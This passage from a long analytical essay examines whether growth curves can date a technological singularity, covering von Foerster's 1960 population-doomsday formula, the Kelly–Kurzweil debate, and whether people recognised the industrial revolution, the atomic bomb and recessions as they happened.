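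The next stage depends on the kind of slow institutions More described. The computer check took about a day, but the Clay Mathematics Institute requires suitable publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians before it awards its million-dollar prize for the solution. *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (Techno-Science, 2026) reports that researchers are trying to turn the code into explanations short enough for specialists to follow. If they succeed, one person may be able to understand the proof in much less than 24 years.

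## Whether a growth curve can fix the date

Nobody has a test that could date a singularity the way a proof checker could date the acceptance of the Riemann proof. Since at least 1960, some forecasters have tried to find a date by extending growth curves fitted to long records of populations, economies and computers. Whether this can work depends on the type of curve. Exponential growth, at a constant percentage rate, has no special date, but hyperbolic growth, whose percentage rate rises with size, does. The most famous date calculated this way is 13 November 2026.

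### The moving bend

Suppose something doubles every ten years, so that its size after t years is x(t) = x₀ · 2^(t/10). Then s years further along the curve,

x(t + s) = 2^(s/10) · x(t)

Moving along the curve only multiplies every value by a constant, so a plot of 1900 to 2000 has exactly the same shape as a plot of 1950 to 2050. Apart from the dates, the only difference is that the numbers on the second plot's vertical axis are 32 times larger.

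On a square graph of the last hundred years, this curve looks nearly flat for decades and then turns upwards, passing 45 degrees about 28 years before the right-hand edge. A person who draws the graph in 2000 sees the bend in 1972, and a person who draws it in 2050 sees it in 2022. If the first person fits two centuries into the same square, the bend moves back to 1962. On a logarithmic vertical axis, where each equal step upwards multiplies the value by the same amount, the curve becomes a straight line and the bend disappears.

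In his essay for The Technium, Kevin Kelly argued that if an exponential always seems about to shoot up to infinity "just about now", then people at every earlier date would have thought so too, and the singularity has always been near. He illustrated this with curves that Philip Winston had redrawn. In the first, progress becomes almost vertical thirty years ahead. When Winston continued the same curve for another ten years, the part that had looked vertical sank towards the bottom of the graph, and a new part that looked vertical appeared at the edge. Each further decade had the same effect.

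Kelly reposted the essay twenty years later and added that a singularity will seem about to happen even after the shift has happened. The curves alone don't support that claim, which depends on his separate claim that nobody can perceive a transition from inside it.

### Kurzweil's countdown chart

Kelly also attacked a chart of Kurzweil's called "Countdown to Singularity". It covers major events in the history of life and technology, and shows how long ago each one happened and how long it was until the next. Both axes are logarithmic, and the points fall close to a straight line that runs down towards the present. Kurzweil's line stopped about thirty years short of his own time. Kevin Drum, who wrote for the Washington Monthly, continued it across the missing years and found that the singularity ought to be happening already. Kelly added that Benjamin Franklin would have got the same result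 in 1800. (Franklin had been dead for ten years by then, but somebody else could have drawn the chart.)

Kurzweil replied that Drum's extension was "utterly invalid". He meant the chart to show that change had accelerated in the past. On a logarithmic axis of time before the present, equal steps lead from 1,000 years ago to 100, 10 and one, then to about five weeks ago, and no number of steps reaches the present. A line on such a chart approaches the present because the chart's maker chose to measure time from there. Kurzweil would extend a straight line only if the chart plots the growing quantity on a logarithmic axis and time on an ordinary one, and only until the technologies behind the growth reach their limits.

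He is right that the line shouldn't be extended, but then the chart shouldn't be titled a countdown, because a countdown requires extending the line to a future date.

Kelly overstated his case too when he wrote that any graph with two logarithmic axes will show a singularity at time zero. Evenly spaced events would give a horizontal line. The line slopes down to the present only if the gaps between events shrink in proportion to how long ago they were. That could happen because events really did crowd together or because people list more events from recent times. Franklin's imaginary chart from 1800 could help to separate these explanations. If the events really converge on the year 2000, with each gap half as long as the time then remaining, the latest gaps on his chart would still be a century or two long, and the line would flatten out. If his line stayed straight as well, the crowding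 would have come from the choice of events.

Sandberg argues that the choice of points may be biased because people have more information about recent times, recent events seem more dramatic, and it is easy to pick points that fit one's expectations, even without meaning to. He also reports that Theodore Modis collected evolutionary turning points from many sources and found that an S-shaped curve fitted them best, with the present about halfway up. Kurzweil replotted the same data and concluded that the rate of fundamental change was doubling every decade.

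Gerald Hawkins based his formula for "mindsteps", or fundamental changes in human thinking, on only five data points. Each gap between mindsteps is a quarter of the one before, so the dates converge on 2053. The formula puts one mindstep in about 2021 and the next in about 2045. It gives only dates, so it can't show whether something that happened in 2021 was a mindstep.

### Levels that matter

Kurzweil agreed that an exponential is smooth and looks the same everywhere. His main defence was that smooth growth can still reach a level at which it transforms the world. When the Arpanet, the forerunner of the internet, grew from 10,000 nodes to 80,000 in three yearly doublings, only a few thousand scientists cared. Ten years later the network grew from 10 million nodes to 80 million. The two periods look identical on a logarithmic plot, but the second changed life for a great many people.

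This is a good answer to Kelly, and it sets the date by the level the curve must reach rather than by the curve's shape. If a quantity doubles every D years, it reaches L times its present size after D · log₂L years. Kurzweil used four methods to estimate how much computing would reproduce the functions of a human brain, and his answers ran from 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁶ calculations per second. That hundredfold range is less than seven doublings, so it moves the date by under seven years if computing power per dollar doubles every year, and by about thirteen if it doubles every two years.

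An exponential can predict fairly well when a quantity will cross a given level, but it can't show that the level matters. Kurzweil's range covers only hardware, and in 2006 he expected engineers to work out the brain's principles of operation within about twenty years. AI developers have since made most of their progress by training large networks on data, without waiting for those principles. Similarly, someone watching the Arpanet at 10,000 nodes could have predicted when it would reach 10 million, but they would have needed to know something about newspapers and shops to predict that those businesses would be interested in a network that size.

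### A curve with a date in it

Hyperbolic growth is different. The simplest equation for it is

dx/dt = a·x^(1+b)

with a and b both above zero. If b were zero, this would be exponential growth at rate a. To solve it, divide both sides by x^(1+b) and integrate, which gives

x^(−b) = constant − abt

The left side falls in a straight line, so it must reach zero on some date. Call that date T, and the solution becomes

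x = [ab(T − t)]^(−1/b)

As t approaches T, the bracket shrinks to zero and x grows without limit. T is a finite-time singularity, and the starting size and the two constants determine its value.

For b = 1, the quantity doubles whenever the time left halves. With 64 years left, it doubles after 32 years, then after another 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. The exponential in the last column starts at the same growth rate and keeps it.

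| Years passed | Years left | Hyperbolic size | Hyperbolic growth rate per year | Exponential size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 64 | 1 | 1.6% | 1 |
| 32 | 32 | 2 | 3.1% | 1.65 |
| 48 | 16 | 4 | 6.3% | 2.12 |
| 56 | 8 | 8 | 12.5% | 2.40 |
| 60 | 4 | 16 | 25% | 2.55 |
| 62 | 2 | 32 | 50% | 2.63 |
| 63 | 1 | 64 | 100% | 2.68 |

If a mind doubled its speed after every year of its own experience, its first year would take one calendar year, its second six months, its third three months, and so on. These periods add up to two calendar years, so the mind would experience an unlimited number of years within that time.

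Kelly's argument does not apply to this hyperbola, on which the singularity can be near for one generation and far away for another. When b = 1, the growth rate is 1 divided by the number of years left until the singularity. A statistician who measures growth of 2 per cent a year can infer that 50 years remain. Ten years later, her successor measures 2.5 per cent and infers that 40 years remain, which gives the same date. On an exponential, they would both measure the same rate and could not infer a date from it. Redrawing the axes changes how steep the curve looks but not the percentage growth rate, so it does not affect the inferred date.

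In practice the statistician would need a long record, because in the first year of the table the growth rate rises only from 1.56 to 1.59 per cent, a change too small for any census to detect.

Small details of the equation can also determine whether there is a date at all. Sandberg records several versions tried by Moravec, who let X stand for the world's knowledge and supposed that computers run at a speed of e^X. If a fixed number of unaided humans do all the research, X rises by the same amount each year, computers speed up exponentially, and there is no singularity. If the computers do the research, dX/dt = e^X, and knowledge becomes infinite at a fixed time.

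Moravec thought that was far too optimistic, so he weakened the link between knowledge and speed, and many of the weaker versions still had a singularity. A small change in the equation can decide whether there is one. With dX/dt = (1 + log X)·X, knowledge grows faster than any exponential but is finite at every date. If the logarithm is squared, knowledge becomes infinite at a particular date. It is hard to imagine measuring the world's knowledge precisely enough to tell the two apart. In a later discussion with Moravec and Vinge, Kurzweil favoured growth that never reaches infinity, partly because he found infinite information so unlikely.

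These models are consistent with what Moravec told Vinge in 1982. Even the equations that reach infinity at time T are smooth at every moment before it, so someone living through the growth would see no abrupt change before T.

Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI research, modelled progress from the point when machines reach roughly human problem-solving ability, but his model doesn't predict when that will happen. In the model, money buys machine researchers, and the more of them there are, the faster the price of computing falls. By Sandberg's figures, the number of researchers becomes infinite four to five years after the starting point at one level of spending, about 11 years after it at a tenth of that level, and 21 to 22 years after it at a hundredth. Cutting spending by 99 per cent therefore delays the singularity by only about 17 years.

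### Friday, 13 November 2026

In November 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and his colleagues Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, at the University of Illinois, published a hyperbolic formula for world population in the journal *Science*. They argued that fruit flies in a bottle compete, so crowding eventually stops their population from growing. But people can communicate, and may become so closely linked that they act like one player in a game against nature. Each additional person might then make it easier for the rest to survive, so the growth rate would rise with the population.

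They collected 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958 and found the best fit:

N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

Here N is the number of people and t is the year. In the notation used above, b is about 1.01. The formula was typically within about 7 per cent of the population estimates, which is a close fit for three constants covering two thousand years. The date had a margin of error of 5.5 years either way, so naming an exact day was a joke. The day chosen, 13 November 2026, was von Foerster's 115th birthday, as Tiroler Tageszeitung's *Warum am 13. November 2026 die Welt doch nicht untergeht* points out.

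Kelly's argument implies that people in earlier centuries would each have found a doomsday just ahead of them. But von Foerster and his colleagues calculated that Charlemagne, with the evidence available to him, would have come within 300 years of their own doomsday date, Elizabeth I within 110 and Napoleon within 30. They thought they were in a much better position than even Napoleon, because they were extending the record by only 4 per cent. The percentage is misleading, because on their curve the population doubles an unlimited number of times in that final stretch.

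The formula gives about 131 billion people for the middle of 2025, which is about 16 times too high. The United Nations estimate for 2024, cited in IBTimes UK's *End of the World Today?* (2026), was about 8.2 billion, and Popular Science's *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (2026) puts the population in October 2026 at about 8.3 billion. Moving the singularity later by the full 5.5 years, with the other constants unchanged, still gives about 27 billion for 2025, more than three times too many.

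It is hard to say how seriously the prediction was meant. In *Dr. Doom and the Housewife*, MacEachern went through von Foerster's papers and found that he had trained as a magician and never broke character in public. He once sent *Science* a withering reply to a critical letter, then had to rewrite it in a hurry when he learned just before publication that the letter was a joke. But the paper's subtitle says the population would approach infinity on that date if it kept growing as it had for two thousand years. Von Foerster and his co-authors wanted people to prevent this by cutting the birth rate to about half. The Week's *Why scientists in 1960s predicted world would end on Friday* (2026) reports that the rate is now slightly less than half its 1960 level.

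### When anyone could have noticed

People disagree about when the population left the curve. Sandberg says the curve has not fitted since 1970. Javier Birchenall, an economist quoted by IBTimes UK, thought the figures made sense until around the 1980s, and MacEachern says the population fell behind the curve around 1993. The web page *End of the world in 2026?* says the world averted doomsday around 2000.

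Much of the disagreement comes from tracking different measures. World population growth peaked at about 2.3 per cent a year in 1963, when the formula required only 1.6 per cent. But the formula required the rate to keep rising, to 2 per cent in 1977 and 3 per cent by the end of 1993, and the real rate fell. By the late 1970s, somebody comparing growth rates could have suspected that the formula had stopped working.

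Someone comparing population totals with the formula would have had no reason to doubt it, because the lead that the real population built up in the 1960s took decades to disappear. James Serrin asked in *Science* in 1975 whether doomsday was on target. Umpleby's "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule" appeared there in 1987, 24 years after the growth rate had peaked. Willms says in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that the population was still ahead in 1994, halfway to the date. For 2000 the formula gives 7 billion, against a real population of just over 6 billion, a gap about twice the formula's usual error and by then plain to anyone.

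Joel Cohen, a mathematical biologist who studies human populations, told Popular Science that von Foerster "got the picture right just as that picture ceased to be right". Nobody knew this in 1960. In 1962, the demographer Harold Dorn wrote that the forecast would set a record "for the short length of time required to demonstrate its unreliability". The formula did fail, but much later than Dorn expected. According to Nautilus' *In 1960, Mathematicians Predicted that Earth's Population Would Reach Infinity* (2026), Birchenall found that the formula was more accurate than conventional projections throughout the 1960s and 1970s, when demographers repeatedly underestimated population growth.

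Some of its flaws were visible from the start. Critics pointed out that the population can't double in less time than a pregnancy lasts. On von Foerster's curve the doubling time falls below nine months in May 2025, so the equation was certain to fail by then. The demographer Dalkhat Ediev told the news agency APA, in remarks carried by the Tiroler Tageszeitung, that biological limits on fertility would have ended the hyperbolic growth in any case. Growth had accelerated mainly because fewer people, especially children, were dying, and once child mortality was low, further declines could add little to growth. People almost everywhere also turned out to want about two children.

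Ediev still thinks the long fit may reflect a real feedback, in which more people produce more knowledge and more knowledge keeps more people alive. Kremer's growth model contains the same feedback. In it, technology grows at a rate proportional to the population, and extra output only adds people. The population then grows in proportion to its square, which is the hyperbolic equation with b = 1.

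### New fits and new dates

In *The Math of Human Population Growth and CO2 Emissions*, Yakovenko repeated the exercise with data from 10,000 BCE to 2023. He found that growth was exponential at first, then gradually accelerated, and became hyperbolic only from about 1700. Extrapolating that hyperbola gives a singularity in 2030. On that curve, the population would be growing by about 30 per cent a year by late 2026. The real figure is under 1 per cent, so 2030 is the date the old trend was heading towards.

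Such dates also depend heavily on the exponent. *End of the world in 2026?* notes that a doomsday around 2100 also fits reasonably well if the exponent is changed to match. The original margin of 5.5 years assumes that the equation has the right form and keeps holding, and neither assumption was safe. Birchenall adds that an observer in 200 BCE who extended the trend since the adoption of farming would have expected the present-day population by the year 1000. An observer in Charlemagne's time might have come closer, but only because he lived further into the period that the formula happened to fit.

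In *Science* in October 2026, Birchenall offered a mock prophecy of his own. If the world's population shrank at Japan's rate of 0.77 per cent a year, the planet would be empty on 5 May 3108. His date must depend on some further assumption, because a constant percentage decline never reaches zero, and at that rate nearly two million people would still be alive on that day. Like exponential growth, exponential decline does not single out any date.

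A slowdown in births doesn't have to end the larger feedback loop if something else can replace people. Alexander's essay *1960* (2019) argued that slower population growth had cancelled the singularity by slowing the supply of new researchers, which machinery only partly made up for. He thought AI might revive the loop by turning money into researchers, in which case output would be the quantity to watch.

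Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, looked for the pattern in world economic output over many millennia. History doesn't follow a smooth line, so he added random shocks to the hyperbolic equation, which gives a range of dates instead of one. A commenter on a forum copy of the paper summarises the result as a 50 per cent chance that output becomes infinite before 2047. Roodman also tried models with land, labour, capital and technology as separate factors, and found that ordinary economic theory produces the same kind of growth if investment in technology speeds up later growth.

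Recent growth fits Roodman's curve less well. On the curve, growth should have reached about 7 per cent a year by around 2020, but the world economy grows at roughly half that. On a simple hyperbola, the time left is inversely proportional to the growth rate, so halving the rate doubles the time left. Counting from 2020, that would move a date of 2047 to about 2074. This correction is rough, but it shows how far the date can shift when the curve's figure for recent growth is wrong.

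Hanson had used the same kind of record and found that a hyperbola fitted it worse than a few separate periods of exponential growth. His version never reaches infinity, so it can only suggest that a faster period may begin some time in the twenty-first century, if each period lasts for about the same number of doublings. *The Industrial Revolution Reconsidered*, a preliminary working paper by Naudé (2026), also describes the economy as entering a growth spiral in about 1700, and treats this as the start of humanity's terminal phase. Yakovenko's hyperbola begins at about the same time. The start of a period of fast growth is much easier to agree on than the end, because the start is in the data.

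### What an infinity in a model is good for

Neither Roodman nor von Foerster seems to have expected anything to become infinite. Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette, who fitted similar curves to population, output and financial data, explained what the infinity could mean instead. In a passage that Sandberg quotes, they wrote that singularities are "not present in reality but foreshadow an important transition or change of regime". As growth nears the date, something the equation leaves out must become important, and the pattern of growth changes. Sandberg compares this to theories of gravity, which physicists use with confidence although they contain infinities that mark where the theories stop applying.

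Population growth supports part of this view. Its pattern had to change before 2026, and it did, but the change came more than sixty years early, in about 1963, and growth slowed. So if a growth law has been fitted correctly, the date when the model reaches infinity is the latest date at which the law can fail. That date doesn't show how much earlier the law will fail, or whether faster growth, a plateau or a collapse will follow. Roodman reached a similar view on the Open Philanthropy website, writing that any system whose growth rate rises with its size is unstable, and that the human future might be an explosion, an implosion or some mixture of the two.

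Johansen and Sornette went further and concluded that the present era must end, and that no innovation of the familiar kind could prevent this, because innovation feeds the growth. Another group of researchers, whose work Sandberg also describes, reached a different conclusion from a model of cities. Larger cities produce more per person, so their growth also heads towards infinity at a finite date, but they run short of resources first and would then collapse. An innovation can prevent the collapse by starting a new curve with a later date, but the intervals between innovations have to keep getting shorter. People in such a city would always have a singularity ahead of them, as Kelly said, but for a different reason, which is that each deadline would be real and they would keep escaping it.

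In his 1998 comment on Vinge, Chislenko suggested that people keep finding such curves because they naturally pay most attention to whatever is about to peak. He recalled that forecasters were first excited by population, which followed a hyperbola for a while. When that slowed, they plotted energy use, which also slowed, then expansion into space, and then computer memory and speed. While the excitement lasts, all of history looks like preparation for that one quantity, and people forget that they recently felt the same about another. Because the yearly gains on an S-shaped curve peak at the halfway point, a trend can look most impressive shortly before it fades. Population growth, for example, peaked three years after von Foerster's paper came out.

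Computing is a bad example for Chislenko, because it kept improving rapidly for more than 25 years after he put it on his list. His warning doesn't show which trend will stop, but it does mean that a forecaster who picks the most spectacular of many curves should expect the trend to fail more often than the fit suggests. Chislenko advised studying the mechanism behind a trend, since extending the trend without one is only a mental exercise, like the calculation he once did with his son of how soon the boy would be as big as a giraffe if his height kept doubling every five years.

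Birchenall is similarly cautious about AI. He thinks current progress may be real and important without leading to endlessly accelerating growth. Alexander at least proposes a mechanism that people could check. If money can be used to build AI researchers, and those researchers make the next ones cheaper, there is reason to expect hyperbolic growth for a time, whatever the curve has looked like so far.

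## Whether earlier transformations were recognised at the time

In his essay for The Technium, Kelly gave more weight to the claim that nobody inside a great transition can perceive it than to his argument about curves. He wrote that a shift to a higher level of organisation is visible only from that level, after people have arrived there. Moravec expected the transition to be smooth because he would understand it, but if Kelly is right, the reason might instead be that Moravec wouldn't know it was happening.

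Kelly says people acquired language gradually and had no sense of crossing into anything new. He imagines cavemen chatting in grunts around a fire 100,000 years ago, when one announces that they are talking to each other, using words. The others have no idea what he means. Kelly says this scene could never have happened. He makes the same claim about the gradual emergence of writing, and of a mind as neurons slowly accumulate in a brain.

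When Kelly republished the essay in 2026, he added a note calling the technological singularity "an ongoing illusion". One reader replied that a phase transition is a change in the rules by which things are organised and does not depend on how steep a curve is. Kelly agreed and admitted that he had confused a phase transition with an intelligence explosion. He wrote that a phase transition could come "any day now", though his original claim implies that nobody would notice it when it came.

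His examples are weak evidence for the claim. The first speakers left no records, so nobody can check whether any of them remarked on what they were doing. A neuron never perceives anything, so we can learn little about people from its failure to notice a mind forming. Kelly also reports a comparison by the investor Esther Dyson, who said that dreamers are unaware that they could wake up. However, some dreamers do know that they are dreaming. The industrial revolution is a better test because people living through it wrote a great deal about their own times.

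### Why the economists expected growth to stop

The historian E. A. Wrigley writes in *Energy and the English Industrial Revolution* that the industrial revolution was "curiously and instructively imperceptible to contemporaries". An ordinary Englishman in the 1790s knew about the revolution in France, but would have been astonished to hear that he was living through another one, which later generations would consider more important. Adam Smith, Thomas Malthus and David Ricardo, the leading economists of the period, didn't recognise it either. They considered whether growth could continue indefinitely and concluded that it couldn't.

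They had a good argument. Production needs labour, capital and land, and only the first two can keep increasing. Food, wool, leather and timber all came from the land, as did the charcoal used to smelt iron. A growing country would have to farm poorer soil or work its good soil harder. Either way, each additional worker or pound of investment would produce less than the one before, and although better methods could delay the result, growth would eventually stop.

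Smith's example was Holland, which he thought had nearly reached its limit, as Wrigley (2003) explains in *The Quest for the Industrial Revolution*. Holland was richer than England for its size, and its government could borrow at 2 per cent when the English government paid 3. Smith took the low rate as a sign that the Dutch were running out of profitable investments, and he expected the same to happen in England.

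England escaped this limit by burning coal. Plants capture less than half a per cent of the energy in the sunlight that falls on them, and an economy that runs on food, fodder and firewood can use only what they capture each year. Coal is a store of plant growth from hundreds of millions of years ago. According to figures Wrigley published on VoxEU, coal provided about 11 per cent of the energy used in England and Wales in the 1560s, half in the first decade of the 1700s, 61 per cent in the 1750s and 92 per cent in the 1850s.

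By 1776, when Smith published *The Wealth of Nations*, most of the country's energy already came from coal, and Londoners had been heating their homes with it for generations. But the economists missed that coal was removing the limit their argument depended on. This was easy to miss because the change was gradual. Coal use per person roughly doubled every fifty years for three centuries, and until engineers developed the steam engine, coal supplied only heat, so muscles still did most of the mechanical work.

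### A revolution with very little growth

The slow pace of growth also made the change hard to see. In 1962 the economic historians Phyllis Deane and W. A. Cole estimated that British output per person rose by 87 per cent between 1760 and 1831, with a sharp acceleration after 1785. In 1985 Nicholas Crafts revised this sharply downwards. His estimates, which Wrigley reports, put growth in output per person at 0.01 per cent a year from 1760 to 1780, 0.35 per cent from 1780 to 1801 and 0.52 per cent from 1801 to 1831, a total rise of little more than a quarter in 71 years. In 1992 Crafts and Knick Harley estimated that productivity, meaning output relative to the workers and equipment used, grew by only about 0.1 per cent a year between 1760 and 1801.

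The economic historian Joel Mokyr used a simple calculation to show how such averages can hide a dramatic change. Suppose that a modern sector makes up a tenth of the economy and grows by 4 per cent a year, while everything else grows by 1 per cent. The whole economy then grows by only 1.3 per cent in the first year, and the modern sector takes 74 years to become as large as the rest. A weaver in a cotton town would therefore notice an extraordinary change long before it was clear in national statistics.

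These revisions are a problem for both Kelly and his critics. Kelly wrote that the discontinuity in a transition "can only be seen in retrospect". Deane and Cole saw one in retrospect, at about 1785, but Crafts used better data and found hardly any acceleration then.

People at the time may not have been able to say when the transformation started, and historians still disagree about it with two centuries of hindsight. In *When Did Growth Begin?*, Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2025) conclude that English productivity did not grow before 1600 and began growing that year. They estimate growth of 2 per cent a decade until 1800 and 5 per cent a decade between 1810 and 1860. In *Six Centuries of British Economic Growth*, Crafts and Mills (2016) find no trend growth in output per person until the 1660s, followed by two accelerations, one before the industrial revolution and one after it.

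Wrigley argues that the main feature of the industrial revolution was that growth didn't slow down afterwards. In 1800 England looked much as the Netherlands had a century or more earlier, with a similar share of its people in towns and about 40 per cent of its workers in farming. Dutch growth later stalled. A well-informed observer in 1800 could reasonably have expected the same to happen in England, and the usual economic statistics, if anyone had collected them, would not have shown otherwise.

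### The people who noticed

Some people did notice that something large was happening. Workers and Parliament could both see, without a theory of growth, that machines were changing who could earn a living. From 1811, textile workers in the English Midlands and the North, who became known as Luddites, smashed machines they blamed for low wages and lost work. Parliament responded in 1812 by making the destruction of knitting frames punishable by death.

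In 1821 David Ricardo added a chapter on machinery to the third edition of his *Principles of Political Economy and Taxation*, and admitted that he had been wrong to think machines benefited every class. He imagined an employer who has £13,000 a year to spend on supporting workers. One year the employer puts half of them to building a machine. At the end of the year he is as rich as before, but £7,500 of his wealth is now in the machine and only £5,500 is left to support workers, so many of them lose their jobs. Ricardo had clearly explained how a profitable invention can hurt the people it replaces, but he kept his argument in the same book that the limited supply of land would end growth.

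The essayist Thomas Carlyle came closest to recognising the transformation as a whole. In *Signs of the Times*, published in the *Edinburgh Review* in 1829, he proposed calling his period the Mechanical Age. He described machines driving craftsmen out of their workshops, and wealth growing while the distance between rich and poor increased. He worried most about the effect on people's minds, because he thought they had begun to treat politics, education and even religion as machinery. The change Carlyle described barely showed in the national averages at the time. By Crafts's figures, output per person was growing at about half a per cent a year.

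The strong form of Kelly's claim, that a transition is imperceptible to everybody inside it, is therefore false. The machine breakers saw the threat to their trades, Ricardo saw how machines could displace workers, and Carlyle saw a new kind of society. But a weaker form remains defensible, because none of them foresaw that living standards would keep rising for generations, which is a large part of what people now mean by the industrial revolution.

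Wrigley says that the generation of Karl Marx was the first to fully appreciate that output was rising fast and would probably go on rising. By his account, the much faster growth began only in the middle decades of the nineteenth century, so people recognised rapid growth at roughly the time it began. Even then, John Stuart Mill, the leading economist of the mid-century, expected the limits of the land to restrict manufacturing in the end.

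The name "industrial revolution" came into common use only towards the end of the nineteenth century. Wrigley (2016), in *The classical economists*, treats this as indirect evidence that people at the time had not understood the change. This evidence is fairly weak because people can recognise a change under another name, as Carlyle did.

### The bomb that everyone recognised

People recognised the importance of the atomic bomb almost immediately. On 6 August 1945, an American aircraft destroyed most of Hiroshima with a single bomb. Sixteen hours later, President Truman announced that it was an atomic bomb, more powerful than 20,000 tons of TNT, and within days newspapers were writing about an atomic age.

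The atomic bomb was easier to recognise as a transformation than the industrial revolution. It arrived at a particular minute, nobody could mistake it for a slightly better ordinary bomb, and the government that built it told the world what it was. People also already had the idea. H. G. Wells had written about atomic bombs in a 1914 novel, and physicists had openly discussed splitting uranium atoms in 1939. By contrast, Thomas Newcomen's steam engine of 1712 pumped water out of a coal mine better than horses could, which gave no one a reason to announce a new age.

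Being close to the work was much less important. Tens of thousands of people at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, helped produce the uranium for the Hiroshima bomb without knowing its purpose, and many found out from the news, no earlier than the public. Moravec was confident that participants would understand what was going on, but for that, somebody would have to tell them or they would have to see enough of the project to work it out.

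*Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (Makrehchi, 2025) compares AI to nuclear technology in its risks and to the industrial revolution in its effects on work and productivity. If both comparisons are right, people might recognise a disaster caused by AI within a day but take decades to agree on what AI had done to the economy.

Even the people who recognised the bomb's importance at once couldn't describe everything important about it. Nobody in August 1945 could know that Nagasaki, bombed three days after Hiroshima, would be the last city to suffer a nuclear attack for at least eighty years.

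### What a perfect witness would leave out

The philosopher Arthur Danto built a general argument on cases like this. In 1962 he imagined an Ideal Chronicler who knows and records everything as it happens. In 1618, the Chronicler would record that some men in Prague threw others out of a window. The record could not say that the Thirty Years War had begun, because the war's length still lay in the future. Similarly, the Chronicler could record Isaac Newton's birth only as the birth of a baby. The paper *What did Danto show?* sets out these examples and then disputes their importance.

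Danto called a sentence that describes one event by referring to a later one a narrative sentence. Historians need such sentences all the time, but a witness could not write them, however much they knew about the present. If Wrigley is right about the industrial revolution, "England was going through the industrial revolution in 1790" is a narrative sentence, because its truth depends partly on growth not dying away in the following century.

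*What did Danto show?* gives a second reason why people fail to describe events properly at the time, which is that sometimes the facts are settled but nobody has the right concept. In 1831 Charles Darwin and the geologist Adam Sedgwick spent hours looking for fossils in Cwm Idwal, a valley in north Wales, and walked past scored rocks and perched boulders without realising that these were traces of a glacier. Darwin later wrote that a burnt-down house would not have told its story more plainly than the valley did. Astronomers have likewise found black holes in old photographs taken by people who had never heard of them.

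Kelly's cavemen, like Darwin, lack the concept they need, in their case language, whereas Danto's Chronicler has the concept of a war but can't foresee how long this one will last. The difference matters because people can invent a concept before they need it. The cavemen would have been better able to recognise language if they had grown up on stories about talking. The word "singularity" has been in print in roughly the relevant sense since Ulam's article of 1958, and novelists have described dozens of versions.

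Kelly could answer that people will look for the wrong thing. He wrote that the speeding up of events would hide the real change, "a change in the rules of the game". The example of the classical economists gives this some support. They had a sound concept of growth and thought hard about its limits, but they overlooked the fuel that was already removing one of them.

*What did Danto show?* argues that this has little practical importance. Everybody already knows that they have to wait to explain something whose outcome is unsettled, and that later ideas may improve on current ones. History isn't special in this respect, since biologists can't tell whether a split in an animal population is the start of a new species until many generations later. The paper is convincing about how historians and scientists should work, but whether a definition refers to the future matters a great deal to somebody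 who wants to know if a singularity is under way. A perfect witness could record the first machine to outperform every human on the day it did so, but not the start of an intelligence explosion as Chalmers defines it, because that requires the gains to continue afterwards.

### A recession with a date a year late

Economists face this problem every time they date a recession. In the United States, a committee of the National Bureau of Economic Research decides when recessions begin and end. It defines a recession as a significant decline in activity that spreads across the economy and lasts more than a few months, so nobody can identify one in its first month.

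NBER's *Business Cycle Dating Committee Announcement January 7, 2008* gave March 2001 as the most recent peak in the economy. The committee explained that it waits to identify a peak until activity has fallen so far that the decline would count as a recession even if activity began to rise again immediately. NBER's *Business Cycle Dating Committee Announcement December 1, 2008* placed a new peak in December 2007. By that dating, the recession was already about a month old when the committee published its January statement.

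Better data in December 2007 would not have solved the problem, because even the data available a year later showed different peaks for different measures. The number of jobs on company payrolls and real personal income excluding government transfers had both peaked in December 2007. Employment as measured by a survey of households had peaked in November, industrial production in January 2008, and manufacturing and trade sales not until June. One of the two main estimates of total output was higher in the second quarter of 2008 than at the end of 2007. The committee has no fixed rule for combining these measures, so it had to use judgement.

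People had recognised the recession before anyone could date it officially. By December 2008, employment had fallen every month that year, and the investment bank Lehman Brothers had collapsed in September. *Do you see what they see?* (2008), a post on the Atlanta Fed blog Macroblog, remarked that the committee had perhaps confirmed the recession rather than declared it.

The committee's rule also shows that an event can be dated as soon as nothing that happens later could change the answer. Some definitions of a singularity could use the same approach. If the condition is that world output doubles within a year, the event is certain once the doubling is complete, even if the economy collapses the following week. Wrigley's criterion has no such point, because growth that has continued for two centuries could still stop. He reports that Jan de Vries and Ad van der Woude, historians of the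 Dutch economy, deny that modern growth is self-sustaining or unlimited. Strictly speaking, Smith could still turn out to be right that growth would end, and wrong only about when.

### A singularity that is already over

In *The Singularity in Our Past Light-Cone* (2010), the statistician Cosma Shalizi argued that the industrial revolution was itself the singularity, and that it had ended by the close of 1918. (An event's past light-cone contains everything that could have influenced it.) He listed what people expect from a singularity and found every item in the long nineteenth century. Technology grew exponentially, and even geniuses could not make reliable long-range forecasts of it. Daily life, society and the natural environment changed beyond recognition. Distance became much less of a barrier, and people embraced the fusion of humans with machines.

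The most interesting item on the list is the creation of vast inhuman systems for processing information, by which Shalizi meant markets and modern bureaucracies. He said they treat even the people who make them up as expendable and keep drawing in more of the world. He called the singularity plainly visible in the past, and asked why science fiction still puts it in the future. He tentatively suggested that understanding comes late, and that people do not yet fully understand the events they half saw. This partly agrees with Kelly, since it implies that most people have yet to recognise a transformation that ended in 1918.

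The economist Brad DeLong took up the idea but used different dates. He divides the history since 1750 into a first stage, up to 1870, that opened new possibilities, and a second, from 1870 to 2010, that set the patterns for what came after. Shalizi's singularity ends about a third of the way through the second stage.

Makrehchi disagrees with the whole approach and argues that no past transition was a singularity in the strict sense, because new norms and institutions eventually made each one governable. The distinction is reasonable but doesn't quite answer Shalizi, because the institutions that brought factories, railways and banks under control were largely bureaucracies, which Shalizi counts among the inhuman systems that the singularity created. The two could therefore agree on the facts of nineteenth-century history and still disagree about whether people had regained control or lost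 it.

The audience member at the 1982 AI conference made a similar claim long before Shalizi, placing one version of the singularity centuries in the past. In this version, which Vinge called Metaman, people and their machines form a kind of superorganism. Vinge expected its takeoff to be very gentle. He didn't record which century the speaker meant or what the argument was, so the remark shows only that the idea is old.

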